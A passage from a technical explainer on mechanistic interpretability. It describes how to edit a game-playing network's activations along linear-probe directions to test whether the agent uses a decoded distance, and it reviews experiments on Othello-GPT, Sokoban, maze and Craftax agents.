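Here $\|w\|^2 = w\cdot w$ is the sum of the squared weights. Putting $h'$ into the probe gives

$$w\cdot h' + b = w\cdot h + b + \delta\,\frac{w\cdot w}{\|w\|^2} = \hat d + \delta.$$

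For example, if two activations are 1 and 0.5, their weights are 3 and 4, and the constant is 1, the decoded distance is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. To raise it by 4, the researcher adds 4/25 of each weight to the matching activation, which is 0.48 for the first and 0.64 for the second. The new activations are 1.48 and 1.14, and the decoded distance is 4.44 + 4.56 + 1 = 10.

A step along $w$ is the smallest change to the activations that has a given effect on the probe, because any component at right angles to $w$ would make the change larger without affecting the decoded distance. Taufeeque and colleagues use this minimal step in Sokoban to raise a probe's score to a chosen level, and leave the activations alone if the score is already high enough. A researcher who rescaled the activations before fitting the probe has to convert the weights back to the original scale first.

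The smallest edit that produces the desired probe output may not match how the activations change when the distance itself changes. Suppose the first activation is the distance plus the number of walls on the board, and the second is the number of walls. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1. To raise the probe's output by 4, the formula adds 2 to the first activation and subtracts 2 from the second. In a real position with the same walls and a distance 4 steps longer, the first activation would be 4 higher and the second would be the same. The edited activations instead correspond to a distance 4 steps longer on a board with two fewer walls, and the change in walls may affect the rest of the network in other ways.

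The researcher can instead edit the activations using the average difference between activations for far and near positions, after matching the positions for walls and other quantities. This difference can be scaled to shift the decoded distance by the same δ. If both edits have the same effect on the agent, the result doesn't depend on how the probe combines the activations.

### What the agent should do next

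An agent can rely on a distance without changing its move when the distance changes. On the 5×5 grid with one goal and one gap, the route is the same whether the decoded distance is 6 or 10. Changing the decoded distance from 6 to 10 should therefore affect only the value, which should fall from about 0.53 to about 0.35 with the reward from the earlier examples.

To affect the agent's moves, the distance has to matter for a choice. Here the agent (A) can go to either of two equally valuable goals:

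```
row 5   2  #  .  .  .
row 4   .  #  .  .  .
row 3   .  .  .  .  .
row 2   .  #  .  .  .
row 1   A  #  1  .  .
```

Suppose goal 1 is 6 steps away and goal 2 is 4 steps away, so a good agent goes to goal 2. A researcher with a probe for each distance lowers the decoded distance to goal 1 by δ at every step. Lowering it by 1 should change nothing, because goal 2 is still closer. Lowering it by 3 should send the agent through the gap to goal 1. On a board where goal 1 is 5 steps farther than goal 2, the agent should switch only when δ exceeds 5. An edit that merely disrupts the network is unlikely to make the agent switch at the right δ across many boards.

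The two probes may overlap. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are their weights, adding a multiple of $w_1$ also changes the second distance unless the two are at right angles. To change only the first, the researcher can use the part of $w_1$ that is at right angles to $w_2$:

$$u = w_1 - \frac{w_1\cdot w_2}{\|w_2\|^2}\,w_2, \qquad h' = h + \frac{\delta}{w_1\cdot u}\,u.$$

In Quoridor, changing the network's activations so that the opponent's decoded path is shorter should make the agent more likely to place a wall instead of moving its pawn. These tests all need a control that changes the activations by the same amount in random directions.

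If editing the network's representation of distance doesn't change the agent's behaviour, the agent may not use the distance, but there are other possible explanations. The edit may be too small, or the best move may not depend on distance in the test positions. The network may hold the same information on other squares, or later layers may compute the distance again from the board. The probe may also read the distance from a direction that later layers don't respond to. A null result is more convincing if the same method changes behaviour when applied to another quantity in the same network.

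Even a successful edit may not show that the agent acts on distance. If the edited direction also carries value, the agent may switch goals because of the value. The coloured goals described earlier, which give the same value at different distances, would help separate the effects of distance and value.

### Editing boards and walls

The clearest successes come from Othello-GPT. *Emergent World Representations* adjusts the activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe gives a different colour for one square. It then compares the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves missed as errors. The average number of errors was 0.12 over 1,000 ordinary positions, compared with 2.68 without the edit. It was 0.06 over 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, compared with 2.59 without the edit. The network could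 not have memorised those unreachable boards, so the second result is strong evidence that it uses its record of individual squares.

The researchers had to repeat the edit at every layer from the fourth to the last. In one example, they changed a disc at one layer and the next layer changed it back. A researcher who had edited only that one layer could easily have concluded that the network didn't use the disc's colour.

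A much simpler edit works just as well when the probe's labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty". Nanda and colleagues added the linear probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" at every layer, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the direction for "empty", to erase a disc, reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

The network may not always need the whole board. From about move 30 onwards, Nanda and colleagues found more and more positions where the correct legal moves were readable in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that the network has simpler methods for the end of the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. But edits to the network's internal board still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors. A game-playing agent might similarly use a distance in close races and ignore it when one side is far ahead, so researchers should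 report the effect of a distance edit separately for each kind of position.

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, edited how two maze-solving networks represent the connections between squares. The networks receive a maze as a list of connections and output a route. To find directions to edit, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a longer list that it learns. Each connection had its own feature in both maze networks, and one network also had a general feature that appeared for all connections.

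Spies and colleagues think the general feature explains why earlier attempts to edit such networks with linear probes failed. A probe's single direction can mix the two features, as with distance and the number of walls in the example above, so an edit along it also changes the general feature.

The researchers added a connection by setting its feature to the highest value found in a sample of mazes, and removed one by setting its feature to zero. They tried each edit on 200 mazes and checked whether the network's route suited the edited maze. Adding connections generally worked better than removing them. In the network with the general feature, adding a connection worked in 35 percent of cases and removing one never worked.

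Each of those failed removals began with a maze that had an extra connection, and this network couldn't solve mazes with more connections than it had seen in training. It was already failing before the edit, so the results are not evidence that it ignores the feature. Distance tests also need to check that the agent finds the goal before the edit, since an edit can't redirect an agent that doesn't find it.

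### Editing routes

Bush and colleagues edited the planned directions that a Sokoban agent stores on each square. They built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. In half the levels, these were routes for the agent to reach the boxes, and in the other half they were routes for a box to reach a target. At every step, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route. They also added the vector for the move onto the long route, until the agent or the box had made that move.

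An edit counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. The success rates in percent were:

| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe directions | Agent's path, random directions | Box's path, probe directions | Box's path, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random directions succeeded surprisingly often. For the agent's path, their results varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points across five sets of directions, so some sets must have worked often and others hardly at all. Disturbing the squares of the short route at every step may sometimes be enough to keep the agent off it. The probe directions were much more consistent, with standard deviations below 3 points. Each half of the experiment used 200 levels, but these came from only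 25 distinct designs, each in eight rotations and reflections.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar edits in difficult standard levels, with the minimal step described above. For four probes, they measured how often an edit changed the agent's behaviour as intended:

| Probe predicts | F1 (%) | Successful edits (%) | At least one success in three alternatives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
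| Direction the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

A good probe score doesn't guarantee that the probed feature affects behaviour. The probe for the next box had a slightly higher F1 than the probe for the agent's direction, and editing along either rarely changed what the agent did. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that only the stored box directions strongly affect behaviour.

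They think many of the failed box edits would have pushed a box into a position where it gets stuck, which the agent avoids. The last column is meant to allow for this by counting a success if any of three alternative directions works. But three independent attempts that each succeed 49.3 percent of the time would produce at least one success 87 percent of the time. The measured 82.5 percent is lower, so it doesn't confirm their explanation. The other three rows are also close to what three independent attempts would give.

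Edits to the agent's own directions show how a null result can be ambiguous. They succeeded more than 90 percent of the time in the levels used by Bush and colleagues, but 7.1 percent of the time in the harder levels used by Taufeeque and colleagues. Bush and colleagues edited many squares in levels with two workable routes. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square, which left contradictory information on the others, and their levels usually had no equally good alternative route. They also found that when they stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it.

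Neither experiment changed a stored length. Bush and colleagues made the agent accept a longer route by editing its directions. Taufeeque and colleagues likewise did not include the value probe, which is the one most closely related to distance, in their main causal tests.

### Editing goals

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, the researchers changed the channels that track the cheese, which is the agent's goal, so that they marked a different square of the maze. This often, but not always, drew the agent towards that square.

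Whether the agent went for the cheese was also related to the length of the path to it and, separately, to the straight-line distance. An agent that only compared shortest paths would not use the straight-line distance. The relationship with path length doesn't show that the network stores that length, because a network can favour short routes without measuring them, as the Sokoban network does through the race between its growing plans.

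Editing the network's activations to move the cheese changes both its straight-line distance from the agent and the path length. A better test would move the cheese between squares that differ in only one of these. On the 5×5 grid with its gap in row 3, the squares at column 3, row 1 and column 1, row 3 are both 2 units from the agent in a straight line, but the first is 6 steps away and the second is 2. If real cheese is available elsewhere, an agent that takes path length into account should go for the false cheese more often when it is on the second square.

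The blog post *Searching for Goals* describes an agent with about 5 million weights that learned to gather resources, make tools and fight monsters in Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Linear probes on its activations predicted with high accuracy which of several goals the agent was pursuing, but probes on the raw observation did just as well. Adding the probe directions to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

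The post concludes that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals. This is a stronger claim than the evidence supports, since linear probes could have missed a goal encoded in a different form, as they did with the colours in Othello. The failed edits add little evidence, because the probe results gave no reason to think that the edited directions were more than a copy of the observation.

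Changing the weights was more successful. The researchers trained copies of the agent on other rewards, such as one for killing cows, and transferred the weights that had changed most into the original. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to do as well as the retrained copy. This shows that the agent can be redirected, but not that it contains a goal variable. As the post suggests, the transfer may only have strengthened habits that lead it to cows.

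### From a wall to a distance

None of these interventions edits a distance. The maze experiments come closest, because adding a connection can shorten the true path, but Spies and colleagues checked the route and did not probe for its length.

Combining the two kinds of edit would test both where a decoded distance comes from and whether the agent uses it. In the grid with two goals, the agent starts 6 steps from goal 1 and 4 steps from goal 2. The researcher edits an early layer so that it represents the wall in row 1 as open. If a later layer computes the distance from the network's record of the walls, the decoded distance to goal 1 should fall from 6 to 2, and the agent should switch to goal 1 if it uses that distance. The same edit to the wall in row 5 should leave the distance at 6 and the agent's choice unchanged.

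The researcher then keeps the opening in row 1 but adds 4 to the decoded distance in the later layer, which brings it back to 6. If the agent chooses by this distance, it should return to goal 2. If it still goes to goal 1, the edit to the wall must affect its choice through some other path, such as a stored route or a second copy of the distance.
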